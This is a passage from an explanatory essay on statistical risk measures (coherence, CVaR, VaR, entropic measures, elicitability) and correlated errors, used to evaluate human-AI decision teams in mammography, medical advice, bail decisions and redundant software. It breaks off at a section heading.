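*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. The properties also make sense for decisions, though some matter more than others there.

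*Monotonicity* means that if one team's loss is no greater than another's on every case, its score must be no greater either. A popular way of allowing for risk, the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation, can violate this. Suppose every decision a team makes has a loss of 1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 1. If AI help then removes the loss from one case in ten, the mean falls to 0.9 but the standard deviation rises to 0.3. The score worsens to 1.5 even though no case got worse, because improving only some cases made the losses less consistent.

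*Translation invariance* means that adding the same loss to every case adds that amount to the score. If an AI's warnings slow every decision and the delay adds 0.1 to each loss, the score should rise by 0.1. In finance, this property lets a regulator interpret the score as the cash a bank must hold to make its position acceptable. That interpretation does not apply in medicine, because no reserve can offset a missed cancer.

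*Positive homogeneity* means that multiplying every loss by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number. For decisions, this property mainly concerns units. Counting harm in weeks instead of days should divide every score by seven without changing the ranking of teams. Rockafellar notes that the property has been criticised. A bank with a holding ten times as large may face more than ten times the risk, perhaps because a large holding is harder to sell. The criticism is weaker for decisions, since anyone who thinks a death is more than ten times as bad as a serious injury can give it a loss more than ten times as large.

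*Subadditivity* means that the score for two losses combined is no greater than the sum of their separate scores. In finance, this means that combining two portfolios should not create new risk. The closest equivalent for AI-assisted decisions is a patient who goes through two steps, such as a diagnosis and then a prescription, and bears the total loss from both. A hospital that has tested each step separately would want the sum of the two scores to be an upper limit on the score for the total loss. Acerbi and Tasche similarly argue that if each branch of a bank has adequate capital, the whole bank should too.

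VaR lacks this property. Suppose each of the two steps independently has a 4% chance of a loss of 1,000. Each step leaves 96% of patients unharmed, so its VaR at 95% is 0. But only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.2% of patients are unharmed by both, so VaR for the two steps together is 1,000. A hospital that approved every tool with a VaR of 0 would approve both, and nearly 8% of its patients would then suffer a loss of 1,000 or more.

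CVaR at 95% is 0.04 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 800 for each step. For both steps together, the worst 5% of patients consist of the 0.16% who lose 2,000 and another 4.84% who lose 1,000, so CVaR is 1,032. That is well below the upper bound of 1,600 obtained by adding the two separate scores.

Handling ties incorrectly can bring the problem back. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that averaging all the losses at or above VaR is not subadditive when losses are discrete. In the two-step example, VaR is 0 for each step, so this average covers every patient and equals 40. For both steps together, it is about 1,020.

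A sample of 1,000 patients shows why CVaR passes. The diagnosis losses of the 50 patients with the highest total losses cannot add up to more than the 50 highest diagnosis losses in the sample, and the same is true of their prescription losses. Their total is therefore no greater than the sum of the two separate tails.

In their 2001 paper, Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call a measure without these properties a risk measure, and compare using one to taking the temperature with a barometer. This seems too strict for a trial of one team making one kind of decision, where nobody adds losses together. In such a trial, the main objection to VaR is that it doesn't depend on how bad the worst losses are. Subadditivity matters in practice when a hospital approves several tools one by one.

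A measure can also be coherent without being good. The mean and the maximum are both coherent, although Rockafellar calls the mean feeble as a measure of risk. Even the loss on a single case, picked in advance to represent all the others, satisfies all four properties. Coherence rules out certain absurd results, but the choice among the remaining measures depends on what the hospital cares about.

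### Spectral and entropic measures

CVaR gives every case in the tail the same weight and the other cases none. A hospital may want a less abrupt change in weight, which it can get from a spectral measure, an average of the losses weighted by their rank in order of severity. *Spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi, 2002) shows that such a measure is coherent when the weights are never negative, add up to 1 and never fall as the losses get worse. It also proposes using the weights to express a person's own aversion to risk. VaR fails the last condition for coherence because it puts all its weight on one rank and none on the worse ones.

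One simple measure adds half the mean to half the CVaR at 95%. Each case in the worst 5% then counts 21 times as much as any other case. Team A scores 0.53 and Team B scores 10.9. Unlike CVaR alone, this measure would also distinguish Team A from a team that makes a minor error every time. However, somebody has to choose and defend the weights, and two hospitals that chose different weights could not compare their results.

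The entropic measure is λ · ln E[e^(L/λ)], where λ is a positive number that the user chooses and ln is the natural logarithm. The exponential makes large losses count for far more than small ones, and this effect gets stronger as λ gets smaller. Team A scores about 0.06 whether λ is 1,000, 100 or 10. Team B scores 1.8, 314 and 931 at those values, so its score moves from close to its mean loss to close to its maximum as λ falls.

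This measure is monotonic and translation invariant, but it is not positively homogeneous and, in general, not subadditive. For example, if λ is 100 and a researcher starts recording losses in units ten times as large, Team B's score should fall from 314 to 31.4, but it falls to 0.18 unless the researcher also changes λ. Rockafellar counts the entropic measure as coherent in an "extended" sense, which replaces positive homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker requirement of convexity (a blend of two losses scores no higher than the same blend of their scores). The similarly named entropic value-at-risk is a different measure that is coherent in the original sense.

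CVaR is probably the better choice for publishing results. Clinicians can understand "the average loss in the worst 5% of cases" without training, but they have no obvious way to choose λ. CVaR also gives some protection against a change in the case mix.

### Can anyone check a forecast of CVaR?

Before installing an AI system, a hospital might ask the supplier to predict how bad the worst 5% of decisions will be, and later compare the prediction with the actual losses. To do this fairly, it needs a scoring rule, a formula that gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The expected penalty should be lowest for a forecaster who states the true value. Statisticians call a measure *elicitable* if such a rule exists.

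The mean is elicitable because it is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. VaR is also elicitable, because it is the forecast with the lowest expected penalty when the penalty is α for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 − α for each unit by which the loss falls below it. At 95%, a forecast that is too low therefore gets 19 times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount. Rockafellar points out that this rule is central to quantile regression, a standard method for predicting quantiles from data.

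No scoring rule for CVaR on its own always gives the true value the lowest expected penalty. Suppose 10% of decisions in one ward have a loss of 20, 0.1% in another have a loss of 1,000, and all other decisions in both wards have no loss. CVaR at 95% is 20 in each ward, so under such a rule a forecast of 20 would have the lowest expected penalty in both. It would also have the lowest expected penalty for a pool with half its cases from each ward, because the pool's expected penalty is the average of the other two. But the pool's CVaR is 29.8, because its worst 5% of decisions include losses of both 20 and 1,000, so the rule would favour the wrong forecast.

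The example also matters for trials at more than one site, because a CVaR of 20 at each of two hospitals does not imply a CVaR of 20 for their patients combined. Subadditivity does not guarantee it either, since it applies to adding losses for the same patient, not to pooling different patients.

The difficulty disappears if the forecaster states VaR along with CVaR. Let v be the forecast of VaR and e the forecast of CVaR, with e above zero. One penalty that works is

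ln e + [v + (L − v)+ / (1 − α)] / e

The part in square brackets comes from the formula that expresses CVaR as a minimum. Its expected value is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the true CVaR. For any given expected value of the bracket, the penalty is lowest when e equals that value. The best pair of forecasts is therefore the true VaR and the true CVaR.

This limitation matters for testing forecasts or training a model to make them. A trial that has already recorded its losses can calculate CVaR directly, without a scoring rule. Banks also use CVaR despite the limitation. Wang and Zitikis (2020) describe it as the most important risk measure in banking practice, now that regulators have moved away from VaR.

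### Comparing two teams case by case

When two teams decide the same cases, there are two ways to compare their tails, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. The first is to calculate each team's CVaR and take the difference. The second is to calculate the CVaR of D, the new team's loss on a case minus the old team's loss on the same case, so that a negative D means an improvement. The CVaR of D at 95% is the average change in loss over the 5% of cases where D is highest.

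The difference between two CVaRs compares the new team's worst cases with the old team's, and these may be entirely different patients. CVaR of D concerns the patients who fared worst because of the change. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an AI may well care about both.

If the CVaR of D is negative, the new team did better on average even over the 5% of cases in which it compared worst with the old one. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* that the new team must then have both a lower mean loss and a lower CVaR at the same level. Its mean loss is lower because the mean of D cannot exceed the average of its highest 5% of values, which is negative. Its CVaR is lower because the new loss is the old loss plus D and CVaR is subadditive, so the new CVaR is at most the old CVaR plus the CVaR of D.

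The guarantee still holds if we subtract from both teams' losses the loss that even the best possible decision would leave, and we don't need to know how large that loss is. This is useful for mammography, where some misses are unavoidable.

A negative VaR for D, however, does not guarantee that the switch lowers the mean loss. If D is −1 in 96% of cases and +1,000 in the other 4%, its VaR at 95% is −1, even though the switch would raise the mean loss by about 39.

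Karimi and colleagues applied the idea to computer programs instead of people. They had an LLM write rules for tasks such as deciding which requests to accept when a graphics processor has limited room. They then compared each rule with first come, first served. When the LLM received the average difference as feedback, its rules were about 30% better than first come, first served on average but worse on 7.5% of the request streams. Over the worst 5% of streams, they were 9.2% worse. The rules reserved room for more valuable requests, which often never arrived on short streams.

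With CVaR of the differences as feedback, the average gain fell by more than half, to 12.3%, but fewer than 0.01% of streams got worse, and the worst 5% improved by an average of 6.0%. Rules written to minimise VaR of the differences at 95% had the same average gain but improved the worst 5% by only 4.1%. In two other tasks, packing virtual machines and placing servers, the rules that used CVaR had the better averages too.

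A negative CVaR of D guarantees a better tail, but the tail can improve a lot without one. For example, replacing Team B with Team A lowers the CVaR at 95% from 20.8 to 1. But Team A makes errors in 6% of cases and Team B in only 4%, so at least 2% of cases get a minor error that Team B would have avoided. The CVaR of D is therefore positive, between 0.4 and 1 depending on how much the two teams' errors overlap. A hospital that required a negative value would reject the switch even though it eliminates every catastrophe.

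Karimi and colleagues found a similar gap when they solved 28,000 small server-placement problems exactly. The CVaR of the differences guaranteed that the tail would shrink by at least 6 to 28 units, depending on the rule, but it shrank by 1,685 to 2,157. The worst cases under the old rule were mostly not the ones that the new rule improved least.

For most human decisions, a negative value is impossible. If the old team already makes the best possible decision in at least 5% of cases, the new team cannot improve on those cases, so the worst 5% of differences cannot average less than zero. Karimi and colleagues excluded one of their eight problems, a job-scheduling task, because the existing rule was already optimal about 35% of the time. In the Swedish trial, radiologists without AI were right 98.4% of the time. At that accuracy, a negative value is possible only if α is below 1.6%, and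 CVaR at that level is almost the same as the mean.

The method also requires the same cases to go through both arrangements. The Swedish trial assigned each woman to one group or the other, so it has no case-by-case differences to analyse. The older study of computer prompts on mammograms does have them, but a radiologist who reads the same image twice may reach two different conclusions, which a computer rule usually won't. Suppose a reader errs at random on 5% of images each time and the AI has no effect. The reader will get about 4.75% of images right on the first reading and wrong on the second. If each error has a loss of 1, CVaR of D at 95% is 0.95, close to the highest possible value, even though the AI had no effect. Researchers using this measure on people would need some of them to read the same cases twice without AI, to find out how much of the apparent harm is ordinary inconsistency.

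## If severe errors are weighted heavily, is the average enough?

The severity-weighted average, which assigns larger losses to worse errors, is 17 times higher for Team B than for Team A, so it reveals Team B's catastrophes without a separate measure of the tail. Many decision theorists would say that this average is enough and that CVaR makes the comparison worse.

### The case for the mean

The argument that the average is enough comes from expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions acts as if minimising an average loss. The size of each loss is inferred from those choices. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000 and a minor error a loss of 1, the person is indifferent between a certain minor error and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe. The figure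 of 1,000 already includes all of the person's dread of catastrophes, so a tail measure counts that dread twice.

Suppose a hospital considers a catastrophe 15 times as bad as a minor error. In 10,000 decisions, Team A's errors add up to a loss of 600, and Team B's add up to 540 (390 from minor errors and 150 from catastrophes), so Team B does less harm by the hospital's own weighting. But CVaR at 95% is 1.08 for Team B and 1 for Team A, so a hospital that chose by CVaR would pick the more harmful team. Team A has the lower mean loss only if a catastrophe is more than 21 times as bad as a minor error, but it has the lower CVaR at 95% if a catastrophe is more than 11 times as bad.

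One of the four conditions, independence, implies that adding cases on which two teams do equally well should not change which team is better. CVaR can violate this condition. Suppose that on difficult cases, one team has a loss of 10 in 10% of cases and another has a loss of 60 in 1%. CVaR at 95% is 10 for the first team and 12 for the second. If we add nine easy cases for every difficult one, and both teams get all the easy cases right, CVaR falls to 2 for the first team and 1.2 for the second. The ranking reverses although neither team has changed any decision. The second team has the lower mean loss both times. Anyone who reports CVaR therefore has to consider how many easy cases are in the test, and a supplier could exploit this.

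In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) use expected-utility theory to model a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the task alone subtracts λ for time and effort. If the person is always right when working alone and λ is 0.5, accepting is worthwhile only when the AI is at least 75% likely to be right if β is 1, or 95% likely if β is 9. A larger penalty alone therefore leads a rational person to require more confidence in the AI before accepting its recommendation.

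Their experiments also show that a team's expected payoff can rise while its actual payoff falls. They trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of a team with a simulated person, calculated from each classifier's own confidence. This expected payoff rose in 10 of 12 comparisons with ordinary training, but the average payoff from the actual outcomes fell in nine. Averaging the losses from real decisions avoids this problem, though it still requires a number for each loss.

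### Where the severity numbers come from

People often agree on which of two errors is worse without agreeing on how much worse. Ranking errors by severity is sometimes enough to compare two teams. If one team has no more cases than the other at or above each severity level, its mean loss and CVaR are no higher, whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. Teams A and B can't be compared this way because B has fewer errors but more catastrophes. Replacing the mean with CVaR doesn't help, since CVaR also requires a number for each level.

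NOHARM, a test of medical advice from AI, shows how researchers produce such numbers. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues describe it in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026). They based it on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, they listed actions that a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 9 (clearly appropriate). An AI system can err by omitting an appropriate action or by recommending an inappropriate one.

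| Severity of the error | Omitting an action rated | Recommending an action rated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 24 |

Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain, and neither omitting nor recommending them counts as a harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it moves down a level.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that base their answers on medical references. Advice from the systems had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, but it would have scored perfectly on a measure that counted only harmful recommendations.

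These percentages assume that a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete, so they are not rates of actual injury. The LLM that graded the answers also often counted an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it. The cases were a selected set of difficult outpatient questions.

The main score in NOHARM is a weighted average. It combines precision (the share of a system's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended), and both give more weight to actions with more severe consequences. Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 by trying many combinations and taking the lowest that kept the ranking of models stable under small changes. That stability is a reason to trust the ranking, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, which the expected-utility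 argument requires. The choice of weight could matter in a close comparison. If a catastrophe had a weight of 24, Team B's mean loss would be 0.063, slightly worse than Team A's 0.060, but with a weight of 20 it would be 0.059, slightly better.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources such as internet search, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource, including AI. The average weighted score was higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did as they had used it.

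The study is headed "harm reduction", but it reports only weighted scores for the physicians. The share of cases with potential for severe harm is available for every AI system but not for the physicians, with or without AI. Their scores could have risen because they made fewer severe omissions, or because they remembered more of the mild and moderate items. The grading of their 606 plans should show which. However, each condition has only 202 plans, so a fall in the severe-harm rate from, say, 15% to 10% could easily be due to chance.

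### Finding the ratio at which the answer changes

A researcher who can't defend one set of weights can report which weights favour which team. For Teams A and B, a hospital only has to decide whether a catastrophe is more than 21 times as bad as a minor error. Team A has the lower mean loss at any ratio above that, so the hospital doesn't have to choose between 100 and 1,000.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to bail decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates risk from the person's age and criminal history. A release followed by a new crime has a loss of 1, and an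 unnecessary cash bail requirement has a loss of ℓ.

If the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after an ordinary release, so the researchers cannot count the unnecessary demands for bail. But random assignment lets them estimate the difference between the two groups, because on average the same share of people in each would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 550 who then stay out of trouble. With it, the judge releases 530, so 20 more people must have faced unnecessary bail. If releases followed by a new crime also fall from 200 to 190, the recommendation prevents ten of those errors but adds 20 unnecessary demands for bail. It lowers the mean loss only if ℓ is below 0.5.

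In the 1,891 real cases, the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to the total. An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge required cash bail in 238 of 943 cases without the recommendation and 243 of 948 with it. These results are interim, and the researchers offer them mainly to illustrate the method.

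They also compared the judge alone with the formula alone. The formula did not decide any group of cases on its own, so the data give only a range for this difference. The evidence favoured the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. When the outcome was violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the result was unclear, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 favoured the formula.

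The method depends on using the mean, because the unknown share of people who would stay out of trouble is the same in both groups and cancels when the researchers subtract one mean loss from the other. CVaR generally depends on the number of unnecessary demands for bail in each group, which cannot be determined from the data. In cases like this, the mean may be the only one of the two measures that a trial can compare. The weakness is that all errors of one kind have the same loss, so a shoplifting offence and an assault both count as a new crime unless the researchers analyse violent crime separately, as they did in the earlier version.

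### Losses that later successes cannot repair

Good and bad luck can't be relied on to even out over many decisions if one loss can end the series, so this common defence of the mean fails in such cases. For example, a person might approve or block the actions of an AI agent with access to a company's only copy of its records. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of destroying the records, the chance of losing them within 1,000 decisions is 63%, and good decisions afterwards can't restore them.

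The expected-utility theorem applies even to a single choice, so it doesn't require luck to even out. If losing the records would close the company, the loss should include everything the company would otherwise have done. This is right in principle, but it makes severity scales harder to use, because the same error does more damage at the start of a project than at the end. A fixed table of severities, like the one in NOHARM, doesn't account for this difference.

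CVaR for individual decisions doesn't solve the problem, since it also measures each decision in isolation. It is better to add up the losses over a longer period, such as a year of approvals, and calculate the mean or CVaR of that total. The problem matters less in most of medicine, where a missed cancer is irreversible for the patient but doesn't stop the hospital from treating the next patient.

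Patients could object to the weighted average for a different reason. If a death counts as a loss of 1,000 and a needless recall as a loss of 1, a programme could justify one extra death by sparing 1,001 women a needless recall. No woman receives both the harm and the benefit, so it is odd to call the result a net gain. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

A defender of the mean can reply that, before anyone knows who will be harmed, the policy with the lower average gives every woman a lower expected loss. This is persuasive if the women face similar risks, but much less so if most of the harm falls on a group the hospital could have identified in advance, such as patients with a rare disease. CVaR gives the worst outcomes more weight, but it also adds up losses across people. Within the tail, two losses of 500 count the same as one loss of 1,000 and one of zero. CVaR also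 doesn't show whether the losses fall mainly on one group. Reporting results separately for each group of patients would address this objection more directly than either measure.

### Protection against a different case mix

CVaR is also useful to someone who fully accepts expected-utility theory. A trial's mean loss applies to a hospital only if the hospital's cases resemble those in the trial. CVaR is the highest mean loss that a different case mix could produce if no case becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as it was in the trial. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it this way, as an average under a worst-case distortion of the probabilities.

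Suppose there are 10,000 cases, each with a weight of 1/10,000, and α is 95%. Someone wants to change the weights to make the average loss as high as possible, but no case can have more than 20 times its original weight, or 1/500. The best strategy is to give that maximum to the worst 500 cases, which brings the total weight to 1 and leaves none for the rest. The average is then the mean loss over the worst 5% of cases, which is CVaR at 95%. Any other choice would move weight from one of these cases to a case that is no worse, so it could not raise the average.

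For Team B, this means raising the share of catastrophes from 0.1% to 2% of decisions and the share of minor errors from 3.9% to 78%. The average loss is then 20.8, which equals the CVaR found earlier.

Such uncertainty can matter even when a hospital is sure of its weights. If a catastrophe is 15 times as bad as a minor error, Team B has the lower mean loss in the trial. But if catastrophes are more than 1.4 times as common in the hospital as in the trial, and minor errors are equally common in both, Team A is the better choice. The trial's patients would need to match the hospital's very closely to rule that out.

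CVaR at 95% is a pessimistic way to allow for a different mix of cases. Because it selects cases by how they turned out, it assumes a hospital where Team B gets 80% of decisions wrong. A real hospital might have older patients or a different scanner, and these changes would bring in cases the team gets right as well as cases it gets wrong.

A milder version limits how far any case's weight can fall as well as rise. A formula in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the resulting worst average is a blend of the mean and CVaR. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at 95% is the worst average when no case can become less than half or more than 10.5 times as likely as before.

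Neither version covers kinds of cases missing from the trial, since multiplying zero cases by 20 still gives zero. Both also assume the team would decide each case as it did before, which may not hold if people's trust in the AI changes with its error rate.

A hospital that knows what is likely to change, such as the share of wrong advice, can do better by reweighting the trial's results directly than by using CVaR. CVaR is more useful when nobody knows what will change.

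### The cases that CVaR leaves out

CVaR gives no weight to cases outside the tail, where harm can still be substantial. If Team B's minor errors rose from 3.9% to 30% of decisions, it would make 2,610 more errors in every 10,000 decisions and its mean loss would rise from 1.04 to 1.30, but its CVaR at 99% would stay at 100.9. *The Value of AI Advice* includes in its loss the effort an expert spends on advice that contradicts the expert's own judgement. If most of that effort goes into cases that end well, CVaR will leave it out too.

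Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) conclude in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk* that training a model to minimise CVaR improves its calibration in the tail but worsens it elsewhere. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk turn out to have the disease. Calibration lets clinicians who disagree about how harmful different errors are use the same predictions, each with their own threshold for treatment.

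Their conclusion comes from splitting CVaR into parts:

CVaR = mean loss + α · (mean loss in the tail − mean loss in the rest)

Despite the minus sign, a model can't improve its score by doing worse on ordinary cases. These cases are a share α of the total, so they add α times their mean loss to the first term, which cancels the amount subtracted. Training on CVaR still allows predictions for ordinary cases to get worse, because the cancellation also removes any penalty for it.

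The trade-off did not appear in the researchers' own simulation of 5,000 patients, 20% of whom had a disease. They measured how far predicted risks were from actual frequencies. With ordinary training, the average gap was 6.4% overall and 21.1% among patients with the disease. Training on CVaR reduced these figures to 3.7% and 7.5%. The researchers do not report calibration separately for cases outside the tail, so worse calibration there remains a theoretical concern. It would still be sensible to check for it before clinicians relied on such a model for routine patients.

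More basically, CVaR adds no information to the error rate when a study records only whether each decision was right or wrong. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that if every error has a loss of 1 and a share p of decisions are wrong, CVaR is min(1, p/(1 − α)). If p is smaller than 1 − α, the tail includes every error and its average loss is p/(1 − α). If p is larger, the tail contains only errors and its average loss is 1. At 95%, an error rate of 4% therefore gives a CVaR of 0.8, while 6% and 60% both give 1. CVaR is then the error rate on a different scale, except that it can't distinguish between error rates of 5% or more, so reporting it would have added nothing to most of the trials of wrong advice.

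The formula assumes one decision per case. If many readers judge each case, a case's loss can be the share of readers who get it wrong, and CVaR becomes informative again. Suppose 100 readers each have an error rate of 4%. CVaR at 95% is 0.8 if they all fail on the same 4% of cases, and 0.04 if exactly four of them get each case wrong. Accuracy is 96% either way, but when all the readers fail on the same cases, a second reader would never catch the first reader's mistakes.

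## When do the person and the AI fail on the same case?

People often argue for adding an AI as a second checker by multiplying its error rate by the person's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this argument to defend imperfect AI assistants for laboratories. The developers of a laboratory safety benchmark had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that the AI would work alongside a researcher. In Radpour's calculation, a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% would both miss only 20% × 30% = 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who spots half of them, the AI would cut missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

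Radpour is right that a mediocre checker can be worth having, but the multiplication depends on two assumptions. It assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning and stays just as careful when the AI is also checking. It also assumes that their misses are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to miss a hazard the researcher missed than one the researcher caught. With these accuracies, the share of hazards that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Radpour acknowledges both problems and describes correlated errors as the most dangerous situation, but the projected gains don't account for either problem.

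Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general formula for overlapping errors:

share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the laboratory example, a correlation of 0.4 raises the share of hazards that both miss from 6% to about 13%.

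The correlation matters most when errors are rare. Suppose a person and an AI each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, both will miss one case in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.1, which many researchers would call weak, both will miss about 11 in 10,000, which is roughly Team B's catastrophe rate. Multiplying the two error rates would underestimate that rate by a factor of about ten.

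### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. To make critical software more reliable, they proposed having several programmers write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the answer most of them gave. The argument for this assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even if the programmers never communicate. They defined θ(x) as the share of all the programmers who might have written the program whose version would fail on input x. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

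P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs will fail together more often than that. For example, suppose programs typically fail on 1% of easy inputs, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 41% of hard ones. A typical program then fails on 5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they do so on 1.69%, nearly seven times as often.

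The best-known experiment on the question came a year later. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and they then ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests.

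If the versions had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed. Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and both versions failed on all 37 of those tests.

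Knight and Leveson tested one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than it would be if failures were independent, not that it is useless. Their result is still a warning about human-AI teams, because students at universities on opposite sides of the country, using different computers, were about as separate as two groups of programmers could be.

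### A reader and a fallible prompt

A person and a machine differ more than two programmers do, so they might fail on the same case less often. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the theory to a radiologist reading mammograms with a program that places prompts on suspicious areas. They considered only women with cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

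The simplest model treats the reader and the program as two separate searchers. The share of cancers that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the *covariance* of those rates across cases. The covariance is positive if the cancers that are hard for the reader are also hard for the program, and negative if the program is best where the reader is worst. This is more hopeful than the result for software written by similar programmers, where the corresponding term is a variance. A variance can't be negative, so those programs can at best fail independently, whereas a person and a machine could in principle fail together less often than that.

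Strigini and colleagues did not think this model was realistic, because a reader who can see prompts may search differently. They therefore turned to a model that allows the program to influence the reader in any way. For each class of cases x, it needs three numbers:

- m(x), the probability that the program misses the cancer
- s(x), the probability that the reader fails when the program has marked the cancer correctly
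- t(x), the increase in the reader's probability of failure when the program misses the cancer

The reader's overall probability of failure for that class is then s(x) + m(x)·t(x). If t is 1, the reader is right exactly when the program is. If t is 0, the reader does equally well whether or not the program is right. (This does not mean that the reader does as well as without the program, which may still be a distraction.)

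They illustrate the model with invented numbers that they consider realistic in size.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Program misses the cancer (m) | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the program is right (s) | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the program misses | 18% | 90% |
| Difference (t) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader's overall failure rate | 14.3% | 60.5% |

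Weighted by how common each class is, the overall failure rate is 0.189. Reducing the program's misses tenfold on difficult cancers alone would lower this rate to 0.171. The same improvement on easy cancers alone would lower it only to 0.187, although they account for about 60% of the program's misses. The gain is smaller because readers already find 82% of the easy cancers that the program misses.

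Even a perfect program could not lower the overall failure rate below 0.166, the average of s, because readers dismiss some cancers that the program has marked. If training halved the rate at which readers dismiss marked cancers, and nothing else changed, the overall failure rate would fall to about 0.119.

Averaging over all the cases gives

failure rate = mean of s + (mean of m × mean of t) + covariance of m and t

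In the example, this is 0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014. The last term, the covariance, is positive because the program misses most often on the cancers where its misses do the most damage. It accounts for more than half of the failures that a perfect program would prevent, and an evaluator who knew only the averages would overlook it.

The choice between the two improvements matters even more for joint failures. In the original example, the program and the reader both fail on 4.8% of cancers. Improving the program on easy cancers reduces this to 3.8%, while improving it on difficult cancers reduces it to 1.5%. The reader still misses many of the difficult cancers that the program newly marks, so the overall failure rate falls less than the joint failure rate.

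Pooling data from easier and harder cases can exaggerate how much the program's misses affect the reader. Across all the cancers in the example, readers fail on 46% of those that the program misses and 16% of those that it marks, a gap of about 30 points. Within the two classes, however, the increase in the reader's failure rate, t, averages less than 9 points. The rest of the gap exists because the same cancers are difficult for both the reader and the program. Strigini and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen within a class if it mixes easier and harder cases. The trials that inserted wrong advice on purpose avoid this problem because the researchers decided which cases would get it.

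The predictions also assume that readers react to the program's hits and misses as they did before. Readers might become less careful as the program improves. Strigini and colleagues think small improvements are unlikely to have this effect in screening, because cancers are so rare that readers would hardly notice the change.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that complacency, the usual explanation, is too simple an account of why a missing prompt makes expert readers more likely to miss a cancer. This is partly because they found the effect among readers who said they distrusted the program. They suggest three other explanations. Readers may cut their search short because checking false prompts has used up their time and attention. They may treat the absence of a prompt as evidence that there is no cancer,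 which the instructions forbid. Or they may become less cautious about borderline signs, and leave a suspicious area until they have seen whether the program marks it. If Alberdi and colleagues are right, telling readers to be more vigilant will not solve the problem, and a more sensitive program could make it worse by producing more false prompts.

### How different are human and AI mistakes?

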